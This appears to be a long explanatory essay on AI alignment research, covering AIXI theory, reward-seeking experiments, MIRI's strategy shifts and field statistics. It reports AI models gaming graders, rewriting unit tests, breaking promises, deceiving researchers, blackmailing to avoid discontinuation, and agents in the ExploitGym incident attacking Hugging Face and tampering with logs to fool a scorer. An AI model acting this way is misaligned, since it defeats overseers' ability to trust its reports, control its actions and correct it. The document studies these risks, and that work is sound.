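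The founders of AIXI Labs, a new safety organisation that Cole Wyeth helped to start, believe by contrast that agents trained continually over long horizons approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They concede that the claim needs to be made more rigorous, and they are unsure how, and how closely, agents would approach AIXI. The belief is most plausible for an agent that gets feedback for as long as it operates, since training would keep weakening any habit that reduced its reward.

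One reader of the organisation's announcement objected that developers don't build such agents. They first train a model on human text, then reward it over short episodes through a fairly secure channel. The reader argued that developers will keep using this method because it lets reward convey what they want, and will lengthen the episodes only if it still does. This seems to describe current practice fairly, though the argument depends on developers noticing when reward stops doing so. Experiments on today's models therefore test Turner's prediction fairly directly. They are weaker evidence about AIXI Labs' belief, which concerns agents that keep learning while in use.

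### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its users want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these aims by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This condition is weaker than Turner's. It includes a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other goal, and it doesn't require any interest in tampering.

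The simplest approach would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which is sometimes revealing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. However, capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. One concluded that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

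Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model further to give it the belief. For each claim they generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

A first attempt failed for an instructive reason. After learning that the grader liked list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python programming language, a model might write more of them because it inferred that users liked them too. The researchers fixed this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure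 is

$$R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader over the users, and a negative gap means the reverse. The design works like the sheet of paper in front of Cohen's camera, which makes two explanations of reward predict different things, except that here the researchers, rather than the agent, were testing which explanation was right.

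Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

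They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities. None had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, every pairing of four authorities (the fourth was an invented EU law) and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority they read about. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

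Coding style is harmless, so the team also tried honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
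|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise were about 68 times as high when the documents said its developers demanded honesty as when they said the grader did. The early checkpoint's odds were about twice as high. The 87 per cent figure is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read the documents. Learning that its developers demanded honesty therefore made almost no difference, while learning that the grader demanded it stopped most of the cheating. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

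As an independent check, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by rewriting the unit tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about cheating, so rewarding one kind of cheating seems to have made these models more attentive to the grader in general.

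This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model treat its grader as an authority separate from its users and developers, but it is much less clear how often this happens. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. That was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model may only mean that the documents didn't work. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has the effect seen in o3.

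The study doesn't refute Turner either. The late checkpoint made choices that it believed the grader would reward, but those choices finished the task or changed the style of working code. It didn't have to give up the task to get the reward, and it had no way to seize the reward process. The study does undermine the more comfortable reading of Turner's essay, which is that trained models have no particular reason to think about reward.

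### Agents that studied their scorer

An incident in July 2026 came closer to the behaviour that the formal models predict. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working in isolation on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

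According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the motive for the attack was to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. In Cohen's argument, an advanced agent experiments to find out what its reward really depends on, then intervenes at that point. Without being told to, the ExploitGym agents put a great deal of effort into the first step and attempted something like the second.

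The comparison has limits. The agents were taking a test, and a strong drive to pass it would explain what they did without any general interest in reward. They also targeted one scorer over several days, whereas the agent in Cohen's argument wants lasting control. The evidence about motive is also indirect, and 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fake. Rerunning the model with a different scorer, or with none, to see what changed would be more informative than many further transcripts. According to critics, the investigators couldn't do this because they had no access to the model behind most of the activity.

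Other companies' models provide evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor that reads a network's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The second finding is more important because it shows that the representation helped the model score. It doesn't show whether scoring well was the model's goal or something it did along the way.

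These models may be pursuing something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning, but that several other goals share these advantages. Examples include scoring highly on the task and getting developers to keep the version of the model that training is producing. Models with these different goals could behave alike during training but quite differently once the grading stopped. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like the pursuit of good results in training and evaluation. This seems the best short description of the evidence, and the behaviour it describes differs from that of AIXI, which always acts to maximise a single quantity, expected total reward.

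### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Some training runs may produce reward-seeking while others don't. One approach to explaining the difference borrows from biology and treats each pattern of reasoning as a trait that spreads when it earns more reward than the alternatives.

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that show some trait, and let $L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log-odds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, uses an equation of the kind that biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form this is

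$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,g$$

where $g$ is the trait's advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its average reward lies above that of the alternatives. The factor $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

According to this equation, a trait's initial rarity does little to delay its spread. Suppose the right-hand side stays at 0.01 per training step. A trait that starts in one answer in a thousand has log-odds of about −6.9, so it reaches half of all answers after about 690 steps. One that starts in one answer in a million has log-odds of about −13.8 and needs about 1,380 steps, only twice as many. This assumes that the trait appears often enough in training to earn any reward, and that its advantage doesn't shrink as the model learns other ways to earn reward.

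Beam's developers tested the approach on real training runs. They fitted the constant on a single run and used a companion equation to predict how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They also used measurements taken before training to predict whether a given reward function would amplify or suppress a bad habit, then changed rewards and filtered data based on those predictions. The habits were mild, such as needless formatting, but most work on alignment cannot predict the direction of a change before training.

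The equation applies to any trait, but the more worrying question is when it favours reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple model to study this. In each training environment, the system can either reason about what the grader wants or use a local skill that works without reasoning about reward. Both can improve with practice, and practice in one environment helps somewhat in similar ones.

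Using more varied training environments shifts the advantage towards skills that transfer between them. Suppose 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over some number of environments. With one environment, the local skill and reasoning about the grader can each get up to 1,000 steps of practice. With 100 unrelated environments, each local skill gets at most 10 steps, but reasoning about the grader can still get up to 1,000 if what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others.

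In simulations, this effect roughly followed a power law. With enough varied environments, reward-seeking came to dominate however rare it was at the start, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the number of environments required by a roughly constant factor. The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives some advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader does not help when thinking about the grader, which its author considers unrealistic.

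Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework breaks a change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. Teun van der Weij and co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, with reward-seeking as a leading example.

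The prediction matters because varying the training environment is also the standard remedy when a model learns the wrong goal. For example, moving the coin during training corrects an agent that learned to run right because the coin was always there. This won't help with a reward-seeker, which will find the reward in its new place.

However, other strategies besides reward-seeking also work in every environment. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic does, and so does trying to do what the user asked. Varied training alone doesn't favour either pleasing the grader or serving the user, because both transfer. Their rewards differ only when the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. If such cases make up 2 per cent of training, pleasing the grader has only a small advantage, but according to the equation it still spreads, just more slowly. Halving the share of badly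 graded cases would roughly double the time reward-seeking takes to spread. This suggests that developers should put at least as much effort into finding errors in their graders as into adding new environments.

This work is mathematical theory about the training process rather than the ideal agent. A laboratory can check its predictions within one training run, but they don't yet cover what a model will do when nobody is grading it.

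### Falling scores and a shelved model

The case that experiment has made models better aligned rests largely on evidence from 2025. Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, set it out in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. Among the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on tests of its code, o3 lied a lot, and most would resort to blackmail in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Leike wrote an internal memo about these worries, but later said it "didn't age well".

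Leike prefers to measure alignment with automated audits. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as an assistant for shopping on the dark web or a shutdown that the model being tested could prevent only by harming people. The auditor tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved over the same period, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

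Anthropic's researchers used ordinary methods to deal with models that harmed people in pursuit of a task. They wrote some examples of good behaviour, some new situations for reinforcement learning and some artificial data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such harm in tests was close to zero. In Leike's account, no theorem about idealised agents contributed to this. Leike also notes that it would be easy to train a malicious version of Claude.

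The models could have behaved well only because they had learned to recognise an audit, so Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this inside the networks. They traced much of Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested to one set of training data. When they removed that data, the model became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had behaved well only because it knew it was being tested, it should have become more misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness plays a fairly minor part, but makes no such claim for other companies' models.

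Audit scores really did improve, and quickly, but Leike doesn't present this as a solution. Researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read what their models produce and tell whether it is good. Every fix described above relies on this, from writing the examples to checking the judge. When nobody understands a model's actions, Leike expects the work to resemble raising a score on a test that researchers can't inspect and only partly trust. Anthropic's team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress.

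Later in 2026 it became clear that the improvement didn't carry over automatically to stronger models. The ExploitGym incident was one sign. Another came in late September, when OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October and was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks.

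The decision supports the empirical approach in one respect, since OpenAI found the problem by testing and acted on it before release. But a few simple interventions evidently didn't fix the model in time for October, although Leike's account might lead one to expect that they would. One case from another company can't overturn Anthropic's record, but it does suggest that whatever worked on the models of late 2025 has to be done again, with no guarantee of success, as models become more capable and independent.

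Even a perfect audit score would leave a few questions open, however good the audit is. The first is statistical. If an audit runs 3,000 scenarios and finds no failure, the true failure rate in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that met a million such situations a day could then fail a thousand times daily. The score puts no bound on the failure rate in situations unlike those in the audit.

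A capable reward-seeker should do well in audits, because an audit is another grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a good score therefore does not distinguish an honest model from one that expects honesty to be rewarded. Training against bad behaviour has a similar weakness, since the model may learn only that this grader rewards honesty in this kind of situation. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9 per cent of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and an auditor who saw only that condition would have thought it fairly trustworthy. For now, changing a model's beliefs can distinguish the two kinds of model, but the researchers are unsure that this will work on models that can notice the change.

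Leike answers that people need only a model about as good as they are at alignment research, which can then take over the harder work of aligning a superintelligence. They can check this model because they understand the field. A reader of the essay replied that copies of one model would share subtle errors of judgement. Human science catches such errors because different groups make different mistakes. The plan also depends on people being able to check the models for long enough to trust them, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

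## What researchers and institutions say about why they changed course

After his doctorate on AIXI, Leike led empirical alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. In a December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he gave several reasons for switching to empirical work, only some of which were criticisms of AIXI.

### Leike's account

In 2012 Leike was a master's student working on software verification who had become interested in general AI by reading about it online. He chose to study AIXI because nobody yet knew how to build a general AI, and a theory that didn't depend on how one would be built seemed "more timeless".

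Two DeepMind results then suggested an answer: DQN, the Atari-playing system published in *Nature* in 2015, and AlphaGo's victory the following year. Leike concluded that deep reinforcement learning "was going somewhere" and that he should work on it. When an interviewer asked him in 2019 whether it would lead all the way to general AI, he replied that nobody knew, but that safety researchers should plan for the possibility. Legg, Silver and Veness, who had all worked on AIXI, also worked on DQN.

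Leike trained as a theorist and would have liked to apply theory to the new systems. He wanted to calculate how much training data a network of a given size needs before its behaviour settles down. Nobody could do this, and in theory the behaviour might never settle down. Theorists had good results for small problems in which an agent stores a separate value for every state. But a neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the values of many states, and Leike pointed out that this can make learning break down even with only two states.

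A textbook example shows how this happens. An agent estimates the value of state A as $w$ and the value of state B as $2w$, so a single number determines both. A always leads to B and there is no reward anywhere, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. Each time the agent moves from A to B, it shifts its estimate for A a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the discounted estimate for B:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w+\alpha\,(2\gamma w-w)\;=\;\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]\,w$$

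With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, every update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If the agent trains only on this step, a small initial error grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. Raising the estimate for A also raises the estimate for B, so the target keeps moving away. With separately stored values, the estimate for A would settle at 0.9 times the estimate for B.

Deep networks are hard to analyse, but engineers can often tune them until they work. Leike thought he could either try to develop the missing theory, which many clever people had long attempted, or use different tools. Agents that people could experiment on already existed, and working on them promised steady progress. He added that experiments make sense if today's systems can teach us something useful about later ones.

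Another reason concerned where safety researchers should work. Leike thought that alignment would come much more from the whole procedure for training a system and combining its parts than from a clever change to an algorithm. He therefore wanted to work inside a project that was building general AI and understand its technology in detail. He doubted that theorists could make everything go well by working elsewhere and giving advice about algorithms.

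In 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a team called Superalignment, which was supposed to solve the alignment problem in four years. The company disbanded it in 2024 after both left. As MIRI reported in its newsletter, Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he then joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier models, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind about where safety work belongs.

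As his last reason, Leike said he had made the mistake of getting lost in technical details that matter for publishing a paper but "don't transfer as much in the analogy" between AIXI and real agents. He didn't say which details, but a likely example seems to be exactly how uncomputable each version of AIXI is.

Leike still thought AIXI was worth knowing about. It suggests what an advanced agent might look like, with a learned model of the world that it uses to plan. It also proves that the reinforcement-learning problem has a solution, at least in principle. The prototype he hoped to see within a few years had much the same structure. It would learn a model of its environment and a reward model from human feedback, then use both to search through possible plans. These two learned models would replace AIXI's universal prior and built-in reward signal. Leike seems to have given up proving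 things about the ideal agent but kept much of his picture of how an advanced agent would work.

The dates support the outline of Leike's account, but the change was probably more gradual than it sounds. He published several of his AIXI results in 2016, a year after the *Nature* paper on DQN. He gave the interview about three years after switching, as the head of an empirical team, and it ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at DeepMind. He conceded that "personal biases" might explain why he would spend more on experiments than other people would. His explanation leaves out pay, job openings and the influence of colleagues, which often matter in such decisions. The interview is therefore good evidence of which arguments Leike found persuasive, but weaker evidence that they made him switch.

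### Safety research joins machine learning

In 2016 and 2017, researchers made it much easier to do the kind of work Leike was turning to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described safety problems in terms that machine-learning researchers could use. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, cover up messes so that it no longer sees any, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways of mopping.

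People who studied AIXI would have recognised two of these problems. Covering up the mess is a form of the delusion box problem, and the socket is a trap from which the robot can't recover. But Amodei and colleagues didn't need AIXI to state either problem, and they proposed experiments that researchers could run on trained agents.

The following year, DeepMind and OpenAI published a joint paper on learning from human preferences. Leike explained the method in a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. A person watches pairs of short video clips of an agent and says which one is better, and the researchers use these comparisons to train a reward model, as in the Hero example. They used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to specify in a formula.

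The reward model turns comparisons into numbers by assuming that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the two clips have predicted totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of 1 in predicted reward gives an option a 73 per cent probability of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. AIXI's definition takes the reward as given, whereas the main task here is to find out what the reward should be.

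An agent could exploit the reward model if people stopped giving feedback during training, as in Hero. Leike attributed this to the agent moving on to behaviour unlike anything people had rated, which the model still scored with complete confidence. He called the project "a kind of small step" and listed many problems it left open, including safe exploration and unwanted side effects.

Three of the paper's six authors, Leike, Legg and Christiano, had worked on idealised agents. Some of the theorists therefore helped to start the empirical turn, so it was not a defeat of one camp by another.

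### A funder's doubts

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported MIRI but had strong reservations about its research. In 2016 it had seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers review some of MIRI's theoretical papers. Five of the papers were on what MIRI then called highly reliable agent design, an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, ignoring efficiency. If the attempt had succeeded, the result might have looked like an expanded version of AIXI.

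Open Philanthropy concluded that this research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work with the same aim. It called the conclusion "particularly tentative", and some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained the reasons for doubt in more detail. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason, and that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But Dewey estimated that if MIRI's programme reached maturity while others did little alignment research, it would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI. Allowing for all the other research that people might do, Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10 per cent.

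The main doubt was whether the theory would ever apply to anything. Dewey could find no case of anyone using a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the best available tests because they were already close to what MIRI wanted to produce, and neither seemed to have been of practical use. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but Dewey considered this a much weaker recommendation than MIRI's.

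Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic. One possible explanation was that MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. Dewey took this seriously because MIRI's work on decision theory also had few supporters among professional philosophers, and Dewey was fairly sure it was good philosophy. But most reviewers had described the papers thoughtfully and accurately, which suggested they had understood them. And MIRI's ideas on other subjects, such as how to specify human values, had attracted much more interest.

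Third, Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This view came mainly from Christiano's writing.

These percentages are one person's judgements, and Dewey expected parts of the assessment to turn out wrong. They are still useful to a historian because Dewey wrote them down before anyone knew how language models would develop. Like Leike, Dewey had nothing against idealised agents as mathematics, but doubted that results about them would carry over to trained systems.

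### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI changed course several times, for reasons quite different from Leike's. Its researchers had moved from AIXI to other formalisms long ago, largely because AIXI treats the agent as separate from its world. From 2013 MIRI focused mainly on agent foundations, and in 2017 it began a second line of research that involved much more programming.

In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) described the aim of both programmes as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, Soares was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but by 20 Soares had learned the better concepts mathematicians had worked out and was no longer confused. MIRI wanted to resolve the same kind of confusion about ideas such as optimisation and alignment. Researchers in the new programme would write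 software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

MIRI changed course partly because it wanted to work faster. Soares wrote that many people there were alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. The only way MIRI had known to speed up its agent foundations work was to hire a rare type of mathematician, but the new programme could also use good engineers. Lack of money wasn't a reason, since MIRI had just had a financially successful year.

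MIRI turned towards experiment, but away from the systems that Leike was experimenting on. Soares thought that an AI built on the same principles as current systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made such systems much more robust. MIRI therefore wanted to find an equally general but much more transparent alternative to gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments that reduce its error. Soares warned that anyone unexcited by MIRI's earlier theories would probably not be excited by the new work either.

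In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon". By December 2020 he had concluded that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI kept the technical details private by default, so outsiders can't easily tell what went wrong. Dated documents are more useful than memories here, because someone recalling the programme years later might well leave out how promising it had seemed.

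MIRI changed course again in January 2024, when it announced a strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of technical research (MIRI, 2024). Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, argued that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, because very little progress had been made, "including at MIRI", and most researchers elsewhere were working on things that missed or assumed away the main difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been more impressive than some of MIRI's staff expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers gave a date for general AI, and the median answer was nine years away.

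Politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Bourgon had attended a US Senate forum that opened with a question about each participant's probability of doomsday. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. It thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

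Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that would help regulators.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or supporting it as an independent group, before deciding to part ways. They called its work "stellar".

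The researchers themselves had not necessarily lost faith in agent foundations. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024), who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, reported having been out of a job for a little over a month and having spent much of the first half of the year dealing with the process that led to MIRI's decision. Demski had not yet found funding but was returning to research anyway. Some people therefore stopped doing agent foundations at MIRI because their employer changed course, and carried on elsewhere if they could afford to.

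MIRI doesn't fit very well into the shift from theory to experiment, although its history is often told as part of it. Its leaders lost hope in theoretical work because they thought time was running out, and they were just as pessimistic about most experimental work. They never adopted Leike's view that researchers could learn to align advanced AI by practising on existing models.

### How many people changed course

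Most empirical alignment researchers had never worked on AIXI or agent foundations, so they did not change course. This is fairly clear even from the rough headcounts available.

A count in September 2025 found the equivalent of about 620 people working full-time at organisations doing technical AI safety research, roughly twice the estimate for 2022. Only three of the active organisations specialised in agent foundations, with eight people between them, or 1.3 per cent of the total. The same count listed ten former technical research staff at MIRI, and if all of them had stayed, the share would still have been under 3 per cent. The departures from MIRI mattered a great deal to agent foundations, but they explain very little of its small share of the field.

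These figures are too low in some places because they leave out many people at universities and independent researchers, including some who used to work at MIRI. One reader from a research centre at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical researchers, not the ten counted. Even if the error were several times larger, agent foundations would still be a very small part of the field.

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify the papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as being about AI safety.

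| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, accounted for 657 of the safety papers, and alignment training methods for 457. Agent foundations accounted for 27, or 1.2 per cent. This comparison undercounts theorists' work, much of which is published on forums or at learning theory conferences, and the language model read only titles and abstracts. Even so, two very different measures both put agent foundations at about 1 per cent.

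Leike joined DeepMind around 2016 and Dewey wrote in 2017, but almost all the growth in safety papers came after 2022. By then anyone could talk to a capable language model. Many of the newcomers probably chose experiments because they had these models to experiment on, without ever having weighed the case for AIXI. This is a guess from the dates, since nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about why they chose either approach.

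Very few people have given first-hand accounts of leaving AIXI, and Leike's is by far the most detailed. His second career went well, however, and people who left AIXI and then left AI safety are much less likely to appear on podcasts. Legg and Christiano contributed to the same shift, but not necessarily for Leike's reasons.

### Those who stayed with AIXI

Hutter never changed course. According to the University of Adelaide's *AIML Special Presentation* (2025), a notice for a November talk, his research has centred on the foundations of inductive reasoning and reinforcement learning since 2000 and has led to over 200 publications. The notice calls AIXI "an elegant parameter-free theory", although Hutter's later work with Leike showed that AIXI depends heavily on the choice of universal machine.

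Cohen, whose doctoral work also grew out of AIXI, kept using idealised agents to argue about real risks. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigned a probability to each of the six assumptions behind the argument about reward tampering, and used these probabilities to estimate the risk that AI will kill everyone. Many researchers would dispute the numbers, but the essay shows that Cohen considered the theory directly relevant to systems people might build, which Leike and Dewey had doubted.

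In 2025 the remaining AIXI researchers began to organise. Hutter (2025) announced a website for people interested in Solomonoff induction and AIXI in *AIT&ML Community Hub*, two days before a London symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning. The next meeting, at Oxford in July 2026, focused on AI safety. The organisers wrote in *Third symposium on AIT and ML AI safety applications* that earlier meetings had attracted mostly academics, and that they now hoped for a wider range of people.

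AIXI Labs, a non-profit in London, was also announced that month. Its core team is Wyeth (founder and executive director), Hutter (research director) and Aram Ebtekar (founding research scientist).

The founders want to use agents built from language models to test risks and safeguards that they can analyse mathematically in versions of AIXI. One goal is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence threatens human survival, so that a pause is easier to justify if alignment proves very hard. Another is to build practical versions of safer agents, drawing heavily on Cohen's work on pessimism. They expect the second goal to succeed only if alignment is fairly easy and there is somewhat more time than many people think. They don't plan to make language models more like AIXI and say they would, if anything, advise against training that does so.

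The founders don't all make the same claim about AIXI. Wyeth holds what the announcement calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Ebtekar is studying whether Solomonoff induction deserves its status as an ideal.

Wyeth also moved away from agent foundations, which he used to spend more time on out of curiosity. He is now concentrating on more direct safety research because he thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon. One reason for the change is that his earlier view of the limits of language models led to poor predictions. A similar belief about timing had led Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI to give up on agent foundations, but Wyeth responded by trying to make theory useful sooner. In 2018 MIRI kept its results private by default, whereas AIXI Labs plans to publish, largely because it thinks there is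 too little time left for its ideas to speed up AI development.

The new organisation's funding suggests that some institutions still support theory. Its main supporters are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Alignment Project, an international programme run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme has £27 million and chose its first 60 projects from over 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Wyeth also receives money from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. This doesn't show that the funder has rejected Dewey's assessment, since it can support one researcher without expecting the whole approach to succeed. The public money may not continue, as AISI says on its page *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar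 programme in 2026.

AIXI Labs currently has mostly theorists, but it plans to do more empirical work from its next round of fellowships. It has advertised a job paying £120,000 to £160,000 a year for a scientist who will build its experimental research almost from nothing. Applicants must have shown that they can design and run experiments on modern language-model agents. They don't need to know anything about AIXI if they know enough mathematics to learn it quickly.

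## Arguments for starting from theory and for starting from experiment

AIXI Labs plans to test its theory on agents built from language models. Few alignment researchers object to combining theory with experiment, but the field disagrees about which should come first. Some researchers think people have to understand agents in general before they can trust measurements of any particular one. Others think that understanding can only come from working on existing systems.

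### Nothing to experiment on

In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that the agents that matter are far more powerful than any that exist, that building one just to experiment on it would be too dangerous, and that existing models don't show the behaviour Altair wants to understand. If all three claims are true, researchers can't study that behaviour by experiment and have to reason about it instead.

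The conclusion also requires that reasoning can succeed without new data. Altair thinks it can, because people already know the underlying laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They don't yet understand what those laws lead to, such as the tendency many powerful systems would have to seek resources and control, whatever their goals. Altair's model is computability theory, in which people designed programming languages that could express any computation before they had built a computer that could run them.

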